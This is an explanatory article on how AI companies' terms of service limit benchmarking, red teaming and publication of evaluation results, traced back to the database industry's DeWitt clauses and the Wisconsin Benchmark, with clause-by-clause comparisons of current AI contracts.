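# Contractual limits on publishing evaluations of commercial AI systems

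## How a contract comes to bind someone who tests an AI system

Companies sell access to AI systems under contracts, some of which limit what a customer may test, publish about the results, or do with the system's responses. These limits matter because outside researchers have found many known flaws in commercial AI by using the products under the same contracts as everyone else.

An evaluation is any structured test of an AI system's performance, safety or security. Most of the best-known systems are hosted, meaning the model runs on the company's computers and customers reach it over the internet. A tester opens an account, sends the model a set of prompts, records and scores the responses, and writes a report. A benchmark is an evaluation whose tasks and scoring rule stay fixed so that testers can compare systems. In other evaluations, which researchers call red teaming or jailbreaking,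 testers try to make a system's safeguards fail.

All of this depends on testers needing an account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) contrasts AI models with search engines and social media. Anyone can query a search engine without an account, and many social media posts are public, but only the person who asked can see a chatbot's answers. The company therefore has unusual control over who can examine its system.

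Suppose a university team wants to know whether a popular chatbot gives unsafe medical advice. The team writes 400 questions phrased plainly, as a worried patient would ask them, and another 100 meant to talk the chatbot out of a refusal. Two doctors grade every answer. The topic is realistic, since *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness.

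### Routes to access

A consumer account is the quickest way to get access. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), a person agrees to the terms just by using ChatGPT. Consumers may not extract output "automatically or programmatically", so the team would have to type its 500 questions by hand. They also may not bypass safety mitigations, which is roughly what the 100 persuasive questions are meant to do.

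With a business account that has access to the API (application programming interface), a tester can have a program send the prompts instead of typing them. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers kept the rule against bypassing safeguards. It also made the customer responsible for everyone who uses the account, and listed students among the possible users. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents, records a newer version in force since 1 January 2026.

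Cloud resellers add a second set of terms. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out other companies' models through Bedrock, and according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, anyone who uses such a model also agrees to the licence or extra terms listed for it. The two sets of terms can conflict. In its own service terms, AWS (2026) lets customers benchmark its services and disclose the results if they supply everything needed to replicate the test and let AWS benchmark their products in return. Cohere, a model developer that sells on Bedrock, forbids customers to use its models for any benchmarking.

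Some testers get access that ordinary customers do not, often before a model's release, under a separate agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some of these testers models with fewer safeguards, and others a view of a model's written reasoning. In exchange, they sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which obliges them to keep specified information secret, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish.

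The remaining route is for the tester to download the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run them on their own machines. The weights come with a licence, but the tester has no account that the company could close. Longpre and colleagues say this is why so much red teaming in 2024 used Meta's downloadable Llama models. Some conditions still apply. For example, Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if the user brought the model's outputs into intellectual property litigation. The medical team could take this route only if the company had released the weights, and even then it would be testing the model without the filters and interface that patients encounter.

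### How agreement arises

An invited tester signs a document, so there is clearly a contract. Everyone else encounters the terms online, and US courts look closely at how the screen presents them. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) describes a spectrum of such agreements. It starts with clickwrap, where the user ticks a box or presses "I agree"; courts often enforce these agreements. In the middle is sign-in wrap, where a line near the button tells the user that creating an account or pressing "continue" means accepting the linked terms. At the far end is browsewrap, where the terms sit behind a link and the company treats use of the site alone as acceptance. Courts are more reluctant to enforce browsewrap, and usually ask whether the user knew of the terms or had conspicuous notice of them.

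Small differences in page design decide these cases. In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks* (2026), a divided federal appeals court refused to hold a video subscriber to terms linked in small grey text beneath two large red buttons. In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage* (2026), another appeals court held a visitor to a website's terms because a notice directly below the button connected the click to the terms, which were linked in contrasting blue. The judges still called the question of conspicuousness "close". Both disputes concerned arbitration clauses, but a company seeking to enforce a limit on testing would have to meet the same standard.

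A careful tester will find it harder than a casual user to argue that it had no notice of the terms. A research team that has read them, and perhaps quoted them in its application to an ethics board, has actual knowledge of them, which can be enough to bind it even under browsewrap. On Bedrock, AWS has retired the page where customers used to request access to each model, so a customer can now call a model with no extra step, though the licences remain available to read. Any acceptance of the developer's licence then depends on use of the model, and a team that had read the licence could hardly claim not to know its terms.

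The team also cannot bargain over the terms. *Getting a Bad Wrap* (2025), a law review survey of California cases, classifies all such online agreements as contracts of adhesion and describes the buyer as the weaker side, who can only take or leave them.

The page that a customer accepts is only part of the contract. Companies incorporate other documents by reference, so a mention in the main agreement makes them binding too. OpenAI's consumers, for example, must comply with its usage policies, its sharing policy and any other guidelines it makes available. An incorporated document can also help a tester. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, which still mentions GPT-3, OpenAI welcomes research publications, partly because of the need to understand weaknesses and safety problems. If the documents conflict, OpenAI's *Service Terms* provide that those terms override the customer's main agreement.

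Working out which documents apply can take some effort. Davidson and colleagues collected the terms of five AI companies in November 2025 and had the most trouble with Google, which had one set of terms for the Gemini API, another for its APIs in general and a separate policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. Companies also change these documents, so a team with a year-long project would need to keep rereading them. OpenAI promises consumers 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm them, but other changes take effect as soon as the company posts them.

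### Who stands inside the contract

A contract binds the people and organisations that are parties to it. OpenAI's 2025 agreement for business customers explicitly binds the two parties and their successors, and gives no rights to anyone else.

For the medical team, who is bound depends largely on who opened the account. If the university's purchasing office accepted the business agreement, the university is the customer and is responsible for what a doctoral student does with the account. If the student signed up alone with a personal credit card, the student is the party to the contract. The position is less clear if a student clicks "I agree" in the university's name without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both require anyone who accepts for an organisation to have the authority to bind it, and a court might well find that the student had none. That finding could free the university from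 the contract but leave the student liable.

Suppose the team emails its results to a health reporter. The reporter has not agreed to the contract, so she usually does not break it by printing them. The company's complaint is against the team. Some companies write their terms with this in mind. Cohere's customers must not "permit any other Person" to do what they may not do, and a ban on disclosure would cover the email. If the reporter opens an account to check the findings, she becomes a party too. Other areas of law, such as trade secrets or the rules against inducing someone to break a contract, can sometimes apply to a person who never agreed to the contract.

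### Four restrictions and when they bite

Four kinds of term can stand between a tester and the public, and they take effect at different points in the work.

| Restriction | What is forbidden | When it bites | What it can suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing ban | Running the benchmark or security test at all | Before the first prompt | The knowledge itself, since no result ever exists |
| Publication ban | Publishing benchmark results or performance information | After scoring | Results that the tester already holds, flattering or not |
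| Approval clause | Publishing without the company's written consent | Once there is a draft | Particular findings or examples, or their timely release |
| Output restriction | Certain uses of the model's responses, above all training other models | When someone reuses the responses | Follow-up work, such as tools built from the test data |

A testing ban can be broad or narrow. Under a clause like Cohere's, the team would breach the contract by asking any of its 500 medical questions, because it is asking them to benchmark the system. A patient could type the same words without breaking the benchmarking rule. A narrower rule against bypassing safeguards bans only adversarial testing. The team could ask its 400 plain questions but not the 100 persuasive ones, so its report would leave out how the chatbot behaves under pressure. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms of most leading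 developers ruled out jailbreaking research in this way.

Under a publication ban, the team can still run all its tests. If the doctors judge 30 of the 500 answers dangerous, the team can tell the company but cannot publish the figure. A ban on "disclosing" results also prohibits privately warning a nearby hospital, while a ban on "publishing" them may not.

An approval clause applies if the company has invited the team to test a version before release. The team sends its draft report to the company, which might correct a real mistake in the grading, object to the 30 transcripts as confidential, or not reply until patients are already using the product. A publication ban with an exception for consent has much the same terms. In practice, though, an invited tester has a contact at the company who expects the draft, while an ordinary customer who writes to ask for consent may never get a reply.

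An output restriction does not affect the report, but it becomes a problem if the team wants to train a small model on the graded answers to flag dangerous medical advice for hospitals. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models, except for classifiers that the customer does not distribute. The team could build its filter and use it in its own laboratory. Whether it could give the filter to a hospital would depend on whether a medical safety filter "competes" with OpenAI, which is at least arguable.

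### What a company can do about a breach

If a tester breaches the contract, the company can suspend or close the account without going to court, and sometimes without advance notice. It can also claim damages, meaning money for the loss the breach caused. OpenAI and Anthropic both send most such claims to private arbitration. Finally, it can ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop the forbidden use or disclosure, and both companies keep that option despite their arbitration clauses.

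Damages may be small. OpenAI's 2025 business agreement generally caps each side's liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, so a team that had spent $300 on prompts would owe at most $300. However, the cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and a company could argue that deliberate jailbreaking is wilful. The consumer terms cap OpenAI's liability but not the user's.

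For most academics, losing the account is probably the bigger worry, because the laboratory can then no longer use the model for its other projects. By March 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, though they withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. Members of the same group reviewed seven developers' policies and reported in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that none offered outside testers comprehensive protection.

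## The database industry's ban on published benchmarks

Database companies have used contract terms that stop people publishing test results since the 1980s, long before commercial AI. The industry calls such a term a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. A database system stores records and answers questions about them (queries), and buyers care a lot about how fast it does this.

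### The Wisconsin Benchmark

In 1981 DeWitt's group was finishing DIRECT, an experimental machine that used several processors at once to answer queries, and wanted to compare it with other systems. No standard test existed, so the group made one. *Benchmarking Database Systems* (Bitton, DeWitt and Turbyfill, 1983) describes tables of up to 10,000 invented records. Because the group generated the data, it could control how much each query returned. For example, one column holds the values 0 to 99 in equal shares, so a query for a single value returns 1% of the records. The queries looked up records, matched two tables against each other (a join), computed minimums and sums, and added, deleted or changed single records. The group ran the queries one at a time, with no other users on the machine, and reported the average time per query.

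They tested commercial products alongside DIRECT and identified the products by name. In the table below, an index is a lookup structure like the one at the back of a book.

| Task | Oracle | Commercial INGRES | IDM 500 with accelerator | IBM's SQL/DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find 100 of 10,000 records, no index | 194.2 s | 38.4 s | 21.6 s | 15.1 s |
| Find 1,000 of 10,000 records, sorted index | 130.0 s | 18.9 s | 8.7 s | 27.5 s |
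| Filter one table and join it to another, no index | over 300 min | 1.8 min | over 300 min | 2.2 min |
| The same join, sorted index | 7.9 min | 0.9 min | 0.4 min | 0.9 min |
| Add one record, no index | 1.2 s | 1.4 s | 0.7 s | 0.6 s |

DeWitt's *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, a chapter he drafted around 1990, reports that Oracle was typically five times slower than INGRES and the IDM 500, a dedicated database machine, on most look-ups. The 1983 paper attributes "serious performance problems" to Oracle. Oracle was not slow at everything, however, and the IDM 500 also needed more than five hours for the join without an index.

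The comparison was not perfectly even. The makers of INGRES and the IDM 500 helped the team with their own products, while two people at another company, Tektronix, helped with Oracle. Oracle also had far less memory for holding data, about 50 kilobytes compared with 800 or more for INGRES and the IDM 500, because it did not run reliably with a megabyte. Giving INGRES a similarly small amount made virtually no difference. The team added that a simple look-up reads each page of data only once, so extra memory could hardly speed it up. This is a good answer to the concern about memory, but Oracle's own engineers might still have found a better set-up.

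Bitton and colleagues left Oracle out of the conference proceedings version, which covers only INGRES and the IDM 500. The longer paper includes the Oracle figures and opens with a note by DeWitt dated 14 December 1983, so retellings that date the study to 1982 are probably a little early.

### What DeWitt recalled

DeWitt's chapter mentions that the chief executive of one company, which it does not name, repeatedly complained to the chairman of DeWitt's department that the study had treated its product unfairly. In an interview for *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002), DeWitt said that Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executive, had called the chairman and told him, "You have to fire this guy." DeWitt said the university was not about to fire him for publishing a paper.

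The story of the attempted firing comes from DeWitt himself, but he was recalling, about twenty years later, a phone call to someone else. Other parts of the story have weaker support, such as the claim that Ellison then banned Oracle from hiring Wisconsin graduates. Dan Luu's *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking* repeats this claim with an "it's said", but neither of DeWitt's two accounts mentions it.

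It is also uncertain whether Oracle wrote the first ban, as most accounts say. DeWitt told Dyck that "everybody soon inserted this clause" and did not say who did so first. Olsson and Xin (2021) credit Oracle in *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, a blog post from the data company Databricks, but they quote Wikipedia as their source.

### Two clauses, word by word

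Oracle's standard licence (July 2024 edition for Romania) forbids customers to "disclose results of any Program benchmark tests without Oracle's prior written consent". Customers may still run the tests. The ban covers private sharing as well as publication, and applies however careful the test is. The clause sets no deadline for Oracle to answer a request and no grounds on which it must agree, so Oracle can refuse by not replying.

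Oracle's wording varies between licences. DLT (2025), which resells technology to the US government, posts a federal licence that covers hardware as well as programs and under which agencies may not "publish" results. An agency on those terms could arguably share its results privately with another agency.

Oracle might gain little by suing for damages. The most obvious harm from an unfavorable benchmark would be lost sales, and the Romanian edition bars each side from claiming lost profits or revenue from the other.

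Microsoft's clause for SQL Server is similar. Brent Ozar's 2018 blog post *The DeWitt Clause* quotes the licence for the 2017 version, which says customers "must obtain Microsoft's prior written approval" before they disclose "to a third party the results of any benchmark test of the software". The clause covers only disclosure to third parties, so a company can share the results internally but would need approval to show them to an outside consultant.

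One of Ozar's readers asked whether every blogger who had written about a slow query in SQL Server was now in breach. The quoted sentence does not make clear whether timing a single query counts as a "benchmark test". In another comment, DeWitt, who had by then worked at Microsoft, recalled a discussion in the SQL Server group in which everyone agreed that the clause should be removed, but nobody pushed for it and the clause stayed.

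### How the ban spread

By 2003 the clause was normal among the big vendors. In *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause*, a column for SQL Server users, Moran (2003) names Microsoft, Oracle and Sybase as vendors that had one. Sybase used its clause against security researchers. IBM was an exception, and DeWitt praised the company for it in his interview with Dyck.

Many companies build Oracle's software into their own products, and some pass its benchmark ban on to their customers. Law Insider's *Oracle Components*, an entry in a library of contract terms, records ten contracts with a paragraph that forbids customers to publish benchmarks of the Oracle software in the product. The paragraph also makes Oracle a "third party beneficiary", which generally allows a company to enforce a contract it did not sign. Oracle may therefore be able to enforce the ban against customers who have never dealt with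 it.

Cloud services then adopted similar terms. In June 2022, Cube, a company whose software connects to many databases, listed ten vendors with a DeWitt clause. InfluxDB's terms barred customers from publishing results, while those of Cloudera, Elastic and PlanetScale barred them from using the service for benchmarking at all. Luu quotes the same kind of ban from Salesforce's terms and suspects this is why public comparisons of cloud reliability leave Salesforce out.

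Open-source licences do not prohibit publishing benchmarks. Ozar points out that, as a result, published comparisons are plentiful for open-source databases but rare for commercial ones.

### Nameless products and audited tests

Academics still needed to compare their own designs with commercial systems. Many tested one but called it "DBMS-X" (for database management system) instead of naming it. Olsson and Xin call the DeWitt clause a primary reason for this practice. Another of Ozar's readers reported that a blogger at jOOQ, which makes database tools, published his timings in made-up units that readers could not compare across products. The blogger had no vendor's consent and did not want to ask for it.

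A paper that tests an unnamed "DBMS-X" can still show that a new method beats some commercial product. But readers cannot rerun the test or use it to choose what to buy, and the vendor has no particular reason to respond. DeWitt thought his benchmark had mattered because it named products. Each vendor responded with new numbers, and the others had to follow. Without names, he wrote, people would probably have dismissed the benchmark as an academic curiosity. He had some evidence for this. After these "benchmark wars", the Wisconsin researchers designed two tests for many simultaneous users and deliberately tried each on only one system. Vendors ignored both, and DeWitt came to think that such caution had been a mistake.

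Another way around the bans was for vendors to test their own systems under common rules. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body, writes benchmarks for this purpose. Its rules for TPC-DS, which tests how well a system analyses large amounts of business data, require an audit and a full disclosure report. Databricks' *Full Disclosure Report* (2021) gives the parameter settings, configuration diagrams and database definitions, which are much of what an outsider would need to check the result.

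The weakness of this system is that vendors choose whether to take part, so a company that expects a poor score can stay away. According to SiliconANGLE (2021), when Databricks published its result, nearly all of the most popular cloud products had no published TPC-DS score, including Amazon's Redshift, Google's BigQuery and Snowflake. Vendors that do take part tune their systems heavily. One of Ozar's commenters quotes a writer of books on Oracle performance, who noted that the fastest TPC result for Oracle's clustered database used 17 undocumented settings, so ordinary customers are unlikely to see the same speed.

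### The vendors' case, and the reply

Vendors have real reasons to worry about other people's benchmarks. Moran, who opposed the clauses, set out their case after a reader from the vendor side wrote to him. A database has many settings, and one wrong parameter or missing index can change a result dramatically. Tuning a system well takes expertise, and even experts can make mistakes. A tester could also introduce a subtle error on purpose to favour one product. If testers need the vendor's approval, the vendor can check the set-up before a wrong result spreads.

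Moran added that even an honest benchmark may lead customers to buy the wrong product, because it measures one workload and theirs may behave quite differently. In his consulting work, the application rather than the database nearly always caused slow performance.

The Wisconsin study shows how much a tester's choices can affect a result. The IDM 500 took more than five hours to run one join when the team wrote it as a single command, but only 108 seconds when they split the work into steps and built an index along the way. Publishing only the first figure would have been accurate but would have badly misled readers about what the machine could do.

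The Wisconsin team published both figures, along with the software versions, memory settings and disks they used. They warned that a slower disk might have biased the results slightly against the IDM 500. A vendor that objects can use these details to rerun the test, find the mistake and publish a correction. A rule requiring such disclosure would deal with most bad benchmarks without letting vendors block accurate ones, as a veto does. Rerunning a test takes time and money, and some readers will see the first number and miss the correction, so disclosure would not remove the vendors' worry entirely.

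DeWitt believed that open comparison had worked. He wrote that vendors wasted some effort on the benchmark wars but also had to fix the weaknesses that the tests exposed, and that the large gaps of 1983 gradually closed. He was judging the effects of his own work, and the products would surely have improved somewhat without it. But customers could hardly have pressed vendors to fix weaknesses they did not know about.

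### Permission with conditions

Some vendors stopped requiring approval to publish benchmarks and set conditions instead. An IBM licence term quoted by Luu lets customers disclose benchmark results if they publish their complete method, install the latest updates and follow IBM's tuning advice. These conditions address the worry about badly tuned systems without requiring IBM's approval. A tester could still face a dispute over whether it had followed "any and all" of IBM's guidance, as the term requires.

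Other vendors added a reciprocity condition, which section 1.8 of the AWS service terms combines with a replication condition. Suppose, for example, that a start-up sells a database under a licence that bans published benchmarks, and wants to show that its product beats Redshift.

1. AWS allows the start-up to run the test and publish the result.
2. The start-up must include everything needed to replicate the test in its publication, and must also give this information to AWS.
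3. By running the test, the start-up agrees that AWS may benchmark the start-up's own product and publish the result, "irrespective of any restrictions on Benchmarks in the terms governing your products or services".

Under the third step, the start-up's own publication ban no longer applies to AWS. This is true even if the start-up hires a consultant to run the test, because the section also covers tests that a customer directs or permits someone else to perform. Read literally, the section applies even if the start-up keeps its results private. A university has no product for AWS to test, so only the replication condition matters for its researchers.

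AWS is less open about beta services. Its terms treat test findings about them, and their existence, as confidential.

Cube's 2022 list quotes Google Cloud terms that required customers to get Google's written consent before publishing test results, supply the details needed for replication, and let Google test their products in return. AWS asks for the last two concessions instead of requiring consent. Google's customers also needed its consent to run any test on behalf of a very large cloud provider, meaning one of Google's main rivals.

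### Databricks and Snowflake

In November 2021 Databricks announced a record on the 100-terabyte TPC-DS benchmark. It also published a comparison with Snowflake, a direct competitor, and according to Cube, claimed to be 2.7 times faster with 12 times better price-performance. On 8 November Olsson and Xin announced that Databricks had removed the DeWitt clause from its terms. The company replaced it with what it called a "DeWitt Embrace Clause", which has the same reciprocity as the AWS section.

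Snowflake's *Industry Benchmarks and Competing with Integrity* (2021) followed four days later. By its own account, Snowflake ran the 99 queries in 3,760 seconds, less than half the time Databricks had reported for it. It reported a cost of $267, compared with Databricks' figure of $1,791. Part of the cost difference arose because Snowflake used the price of its standard edition, saying the test did not need the more expensive one. It said Databricks' figures for Snowflake were neither audited nor reproducible, and told readers how to rerun the test in about an hour for a few hundred dollars.

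Databricks stood by its results. According to *And The Winner Of The Cloud Data Warehouse Benchmark War Is…Nobody*, a post by Yellowbrick, another competitor, Databricks replied that Snowflake had used data tuned for Snowflake's system instead of the raw data from the official generator.

Both sides of the older argument can cite this dispute. Two expert companies ran the same public test on the same product and disagreed about its cost by a factor of nearly seven, which is the kind of conflict vendors had warned about. But because Snowflake published its steps, Databricks could dispute a specific point, and anyone with a few hundred dollars could investigate it.

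Olsson and Xin counted Snowflake among the vendors with a DeWitt clause, yet in its public reply Snowflake complained about accuracy and fairness and did not mention a breach of contract. Snowflake also changed its acceptable use policy to reflect the principle that published benchmarks should be fair, transparent and replicable. The following June, Cube listed it among the vendors without a ban. SingleStore, another database company, dropped its clause too.

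Snowflake promised in 2021 not to publish synthetic benchmarks of its own, but later did. Its post *Why Real Workload Performance is the Metric that Matters*, about a new Databricks product called Reyden, reports that Snowflake finished a standard TPC test in 28.2 seconds and Reyden took 71. The post again includes instructions for repeating the test.

### Which vendors still have a ban

Oracle still had its ban in March 2026, when DLT (2026) reposted the federal licence with the benchmark term still in it. For Microsoft, Google and Databricks, the table gives the wording that Cube recorded in 2022, and the companies may have changed it since.

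| Vendor | Condition for publishing benchmark results | Date of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Oracle's written consent | March 2026 |
| Microsoft SQL Server | Microsoft's written approval | June 2022 |
| Google Cloud | Google's written consent, replication details and reciprocity | June 2022 |
| AWS | Replication details and reciprocity | May 2026 |
| Databricks | Replication details and reciprocity; no results for beta services | June 2022 |
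| Snowflake | Fair, transparent and replicable tests; no previews | November 2021 |

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Much of this argument also applies to AI. A model's score depends on its settings and on how the tester words the prompts, so AI companies can also complain of careless or rigged tests, and testers can respond by publishing their set-up. However, a replication condition would need some adjustment for AI, because instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards could help someone misuse it, whereas instructions for reproducing a slow database join are harmless.

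The bigger difference is who gets hurt when a result stays secret. A slow database mostly hurts the company that bought it, and Oracle's clause still lets that company test the database on its own workload and choose another product. An AI evaluation may instead reveal a danger to people who are unlikely to run their own tests. If the medical team from the earlier example finds dangerous answers, the people who most need to know are patients. Databases can endanger outsiders too, since a security flaw exposes everyone whose records they hold, but the Wisconsin Benchmark and its successors measured speed.

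Competition may also do less to counter publication bans in AI. Databricks expected to win its comparison with Snowflake, so it had a commercial reason to publish the results and then to attack publication bans. An AI company has less to gain from showing that a rival's model gives dangerous advice if its own model might fail the same test.

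## Bans on benchmarking and publishing in AI services' terms

Some AI companies now use terms much like those of the database vendors. Luma AI sells models that generate images and video. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 14 May, forbid customers to "publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, imposes nearly the same ban on enterprise customers in its *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026). For at least 16 months, xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, forbade its business customers even to run benchmarks with software tools. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain neither kind of ban.

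### What the bans cover

Luma AI and Cognition ban customers from publishing any performance information, even if it doesn't name a competitor. Publishing the score of Cognition's Devin on a single test would break the rule. Cognition does not define "performance information". The phrase could cover a blog post complaining that Devin spent six hours on a small bug, but it is less clear whether it covers a review that calls the product slow without giving figures.

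It is also unclear whether a safety result counts as "performance information". A company could argue that how often a model gives dangerous answers is a measure of its performance. A tester could reply that the phrase comes from software contracts, where it meant speed and reliability. Courts often read an unclear term against the company that wrote it, which would help the tester, but few universities would want to rely on that.

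Cognition's customers may not "publicly publish" results, which leaves them free to compare them privately. Pond5, a stock-footage marketplace with an AI video service, uses wording closer to Oracle's. Its customers may not "distribute or disclose to third parties" any benchmarking results or performance data without written permission.

Luma AI also bans some kinds of testing. Customers may not "conduct any security or vulnerability test of the Services", and they may not use software tools or agents to operate the service, so a researcher who wanted 500 video clips would have to request them by hand. Another rule in the list forbids use "in a manner otherwise detrimental to Luma's business". That might cover a critical report even if Luma AI deleted its publication ban, although a court might limit the phrase to commercial use and competition, which the neighboring rules address. Luma AI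 can suspend a customer immediately for breaking any rule in the list.

### Asking for consent

Cognition's publication ban has no exception for consent, although another item in the same list lets customers build competing products or train models if Cognition approves in writing. Cognition could still allow a publication by waiving its own terms, but the contract gives customers no procedure for asking.

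Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* (2026), dated 8 June, kept the ban in the same words but changed the consequences of a breach. Under the January terms, Cognition could end the contract as soon as a customer broke a use restriction. Under the June agreement, a customer generally has 30 days after written notice to fix any breach that can be fixed, and taking down a blog post might count as a fix. Cognition can still suspend access in the meantime if it sees a credible risk of harm or liability.

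Luma AI's *API Terms of Use* (2026), dated 28 April, requires API customers to get written consent to "conduct, facilitate, or publish any performance benchmarks or competitive analyses". Customers may run unpublished performance and security tests without consent if the tests are for their own use and relate to their integration of the service. They need consent for penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into the system. If these terms conflict with Luma AI's other terms, the API terms prevail.

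The exception for internal tests suits a company that is building a product on Luma AI's models. A university team usually has no integration, so it may need consent before its first test. Even with consent, the team would face a separate rule against adding the outputs to an "evaluation dataset" used to develop any AI model.

### Different rules for different accounts

A company may restrict some customers and not others. Cognition's enterprise contract has an explicit publication ban, but its *Platform Terms of Service* (3 April 2025), which apply to people who sign up for Devin on the website, do not. The platform terms do limit customers to "internal business purposes". Cognition could argue that a public benchmark is not internal, but that argument is weaker than one based on an explicit ban.

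An academic or journalist would probably sign up on the website, so the ban in the enterprise terms mostly restricts large companies, which may know the most about how well Devin works. A bank that has given Devin thousands of tasks could count how many of the resulting code changes its engineers accepted. That figure would be more informative to other buyers than an outsider's test on 50 problems, but the terms allow the bank only to use it internally, not to publish it.

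Cognition publishes this kind of information about other companies. Its FrontierCode benchmark, which reached version 2.0 in October 2026, grades rival models' code changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. This does not violate Cognition's own publication ban, which binds only its customers. But the arrangement is one-sided, because Cognition's enterprise contract has no reciprocity condition like AWS's.

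Cognition may share the database vendors' worry about badly configured tests. The worry is reasonable, because a coding agent's results depend on the instructions and code it receives, but it applies equally to Cognition's tests of its rivals.

### How xAI's ban changed

xAI's *Terms of Service* (2024), the enterprise version of 23 December, forbade customers to use tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark" its services. Someone typing questions by hand might have avoided the rule, but API customers send their questions by program, so it covered almost any serious test. It had no exception for consent or for internal tests. The same contract also required customers to evaluate the accuracy of Grok's output for their own use. A careful customer would naturally do this by running a set of test questions through the API, which looks very much like a benchmark.

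The June 2025 version of xAI's *Terms of Service* kept the ban, as did the *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 12 May. In December 2024, the contract capped each side's liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. The May 2026 version removed that cap for breaches of several sections, including the one with the benchmarking ban.

The company now contracts as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, or SpaceXSI. The enterprise version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, no longer has the list that contained the benchmarking ban. Customers must instead follow the acceptable use policy and use the services only as the agreement authorises. These restrictions would not stop the medical team in the earlier example from sending its 400 plainly worded questions to Grok through the API.

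SpaceXSI has dropped its general ban on testing but kept a narrower one that covers much safety research, including the 100 persuasive questions. Its acceptable use policy (SpaceXSI, 2026), which took effect on 14 August, applies to both consumers and businesses and prohibits "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection". (In prompt injection, a tester hides instructions in material that the model will read.) The policy exempts members of an official red team and people with the company's written consent from its rule against circumventing safeguards.

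### Results that a contract makes confidential

The October version also keeps a term that could work as a publication ban. Like the versions of December 2024 and May 2026, it treats "performance information relating to the Services" as the company's confidential information, even if it is not marked confidential. Under SpaceXSI's current wording, a customer may share such information only with its staff, its advisers and a few others who need it, unless SpaceXSI approves wider disclosure in writing.

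It is debatable whether this covers a score that the customer calculated itself. The customer's best argument is that the definition begins with information that one party "disclosed" to the other, and SpaceXSI never disclosed the score. On this reading, the term protects things like uptime figures that a salesperson passes on. The agreement also says that customers own Grok's responses, which it treats as the customer's confidential information. If the term did cover the customer's own score, a team could apparently publish 100 transcripts but not the number of failures in them.

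SpaceXSI would answer that the agreement specifically names performance information and does not limit it to the company's own figures. The agreement makes an exception for information that a customer develops independently, but only if the customer used no confidential information. Since the agreement treats the services themselves as confidential, almost any test of Grok would fail that condition. This reading produces odd results, but it fits the text well enough that a university's lawyers would probably advise against publishing without approval.

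The exception for public information is more useful to testers. If someone with no duty of secrecy publishes a score for Grok, an enterprise customer can repeat that score. SpaceXSI needs the exception too, because the agreement lists its own terms as confidential even though the company posts them on its website.

Misreading this term could be expensive because SpaceXSI's liability cap does not apply to breaches of confidentiality or of the acceptable use policy. The company can also claim lost profits if the breach amounts to wilful misconduct. The duty of secrecy lasts for five years after the contract ends, or longer for trade secrets.

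SpaceXSI's publicity clause might also cause trouble, because it bars each side from using the other's "name, logos, or marks" without written approval. Read literally, it would stop a customer from printing "Grok" in a results table. The customer would have to write "Model X" instead, much as database researchers wrote "DBMS-X". Such clauses are normally meant to stop companies from implying an endorsement, and a court would probably read this one that way.

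General confidentiality clauses are much weaker than SpaceXSI's. Anthropic's protects information the parties share that is labelled confidential or is obviously confidential. The score from a customer's own test is neither, and it comes from prompts and responses that the contract treats as the customer's confidential information. Cognition's website terms have a similar clause, which is slightly broader because it covers information about products that Cognition "makes available". These clauses would matter if the company had given the tester something secret, such as early access to an unreleased feature or its own internal test results.

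### Contracts without a publication ban

Anthropic's commercial terms restrict competing products, resale and reverse engineering, but not benchmarking or publishing. They also incorporate a separate usage policy, which a customer would also need to check. The restrictions in OpenAI's Business Terms, which preceded its current services agreement, did not include a publication ban either. Those terms also incorporated OpenAI's research-friendly sharing and publication policy.

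Google's terms depend on the product. Developers who use the Gemini API must accept the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since 23 March, and Google's general API terms. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* cover AI products before their general release. Customers may use these products only for evaluation and testing, and may not disclose the generated output to third parties without Google's written permission.

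This restriction is unusual because it applies more clearly to a model's responses than to test results based on them. A tester could argue that a failure rate is not "Generated Output" and publish it, but could not show readers the responses behind it. Google exempts some models, including Gemini 3 Flash, from the rule when customers use them through its agent platform.

For Claude models on Bedrock, AWS reproduces Anthropic's requirement to follow the usage policy. Cohere's benchmarking ban on Bedrock is broader than xAI's was, because it does not depend on the use of tools.

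| Contract | Date | Testing | Publishing | Consent exception | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luma AI, standard terms | 14 May 2026 | No security or vulnerability tests | Banned, including all performance information | Only if an order or the terms permit it | Individuals and organisations |
| Luma AI, API terms | 28 April 2026 | No benchmarks, except internal tests for an integration | Benchmarks and competitive analyses banned | Yes | API customers |
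| Cognition, enterprise | 8 June 2026 | No benchmarking ban | Banned, including all performance information | No | Enterprise |
| Cognition, website sign-up | 3 April 2025 | No benchmarking ban | No ban | Not needed | Self-service |
| xAI, enterprise | 12 May 2026 | No benchmarking with tools | Performance information confidential | No | Business |
| SpaceXSI, enterprise | 27 October 2026 | No jailbreaking | Performance information confidential | Yes, for both | Business |
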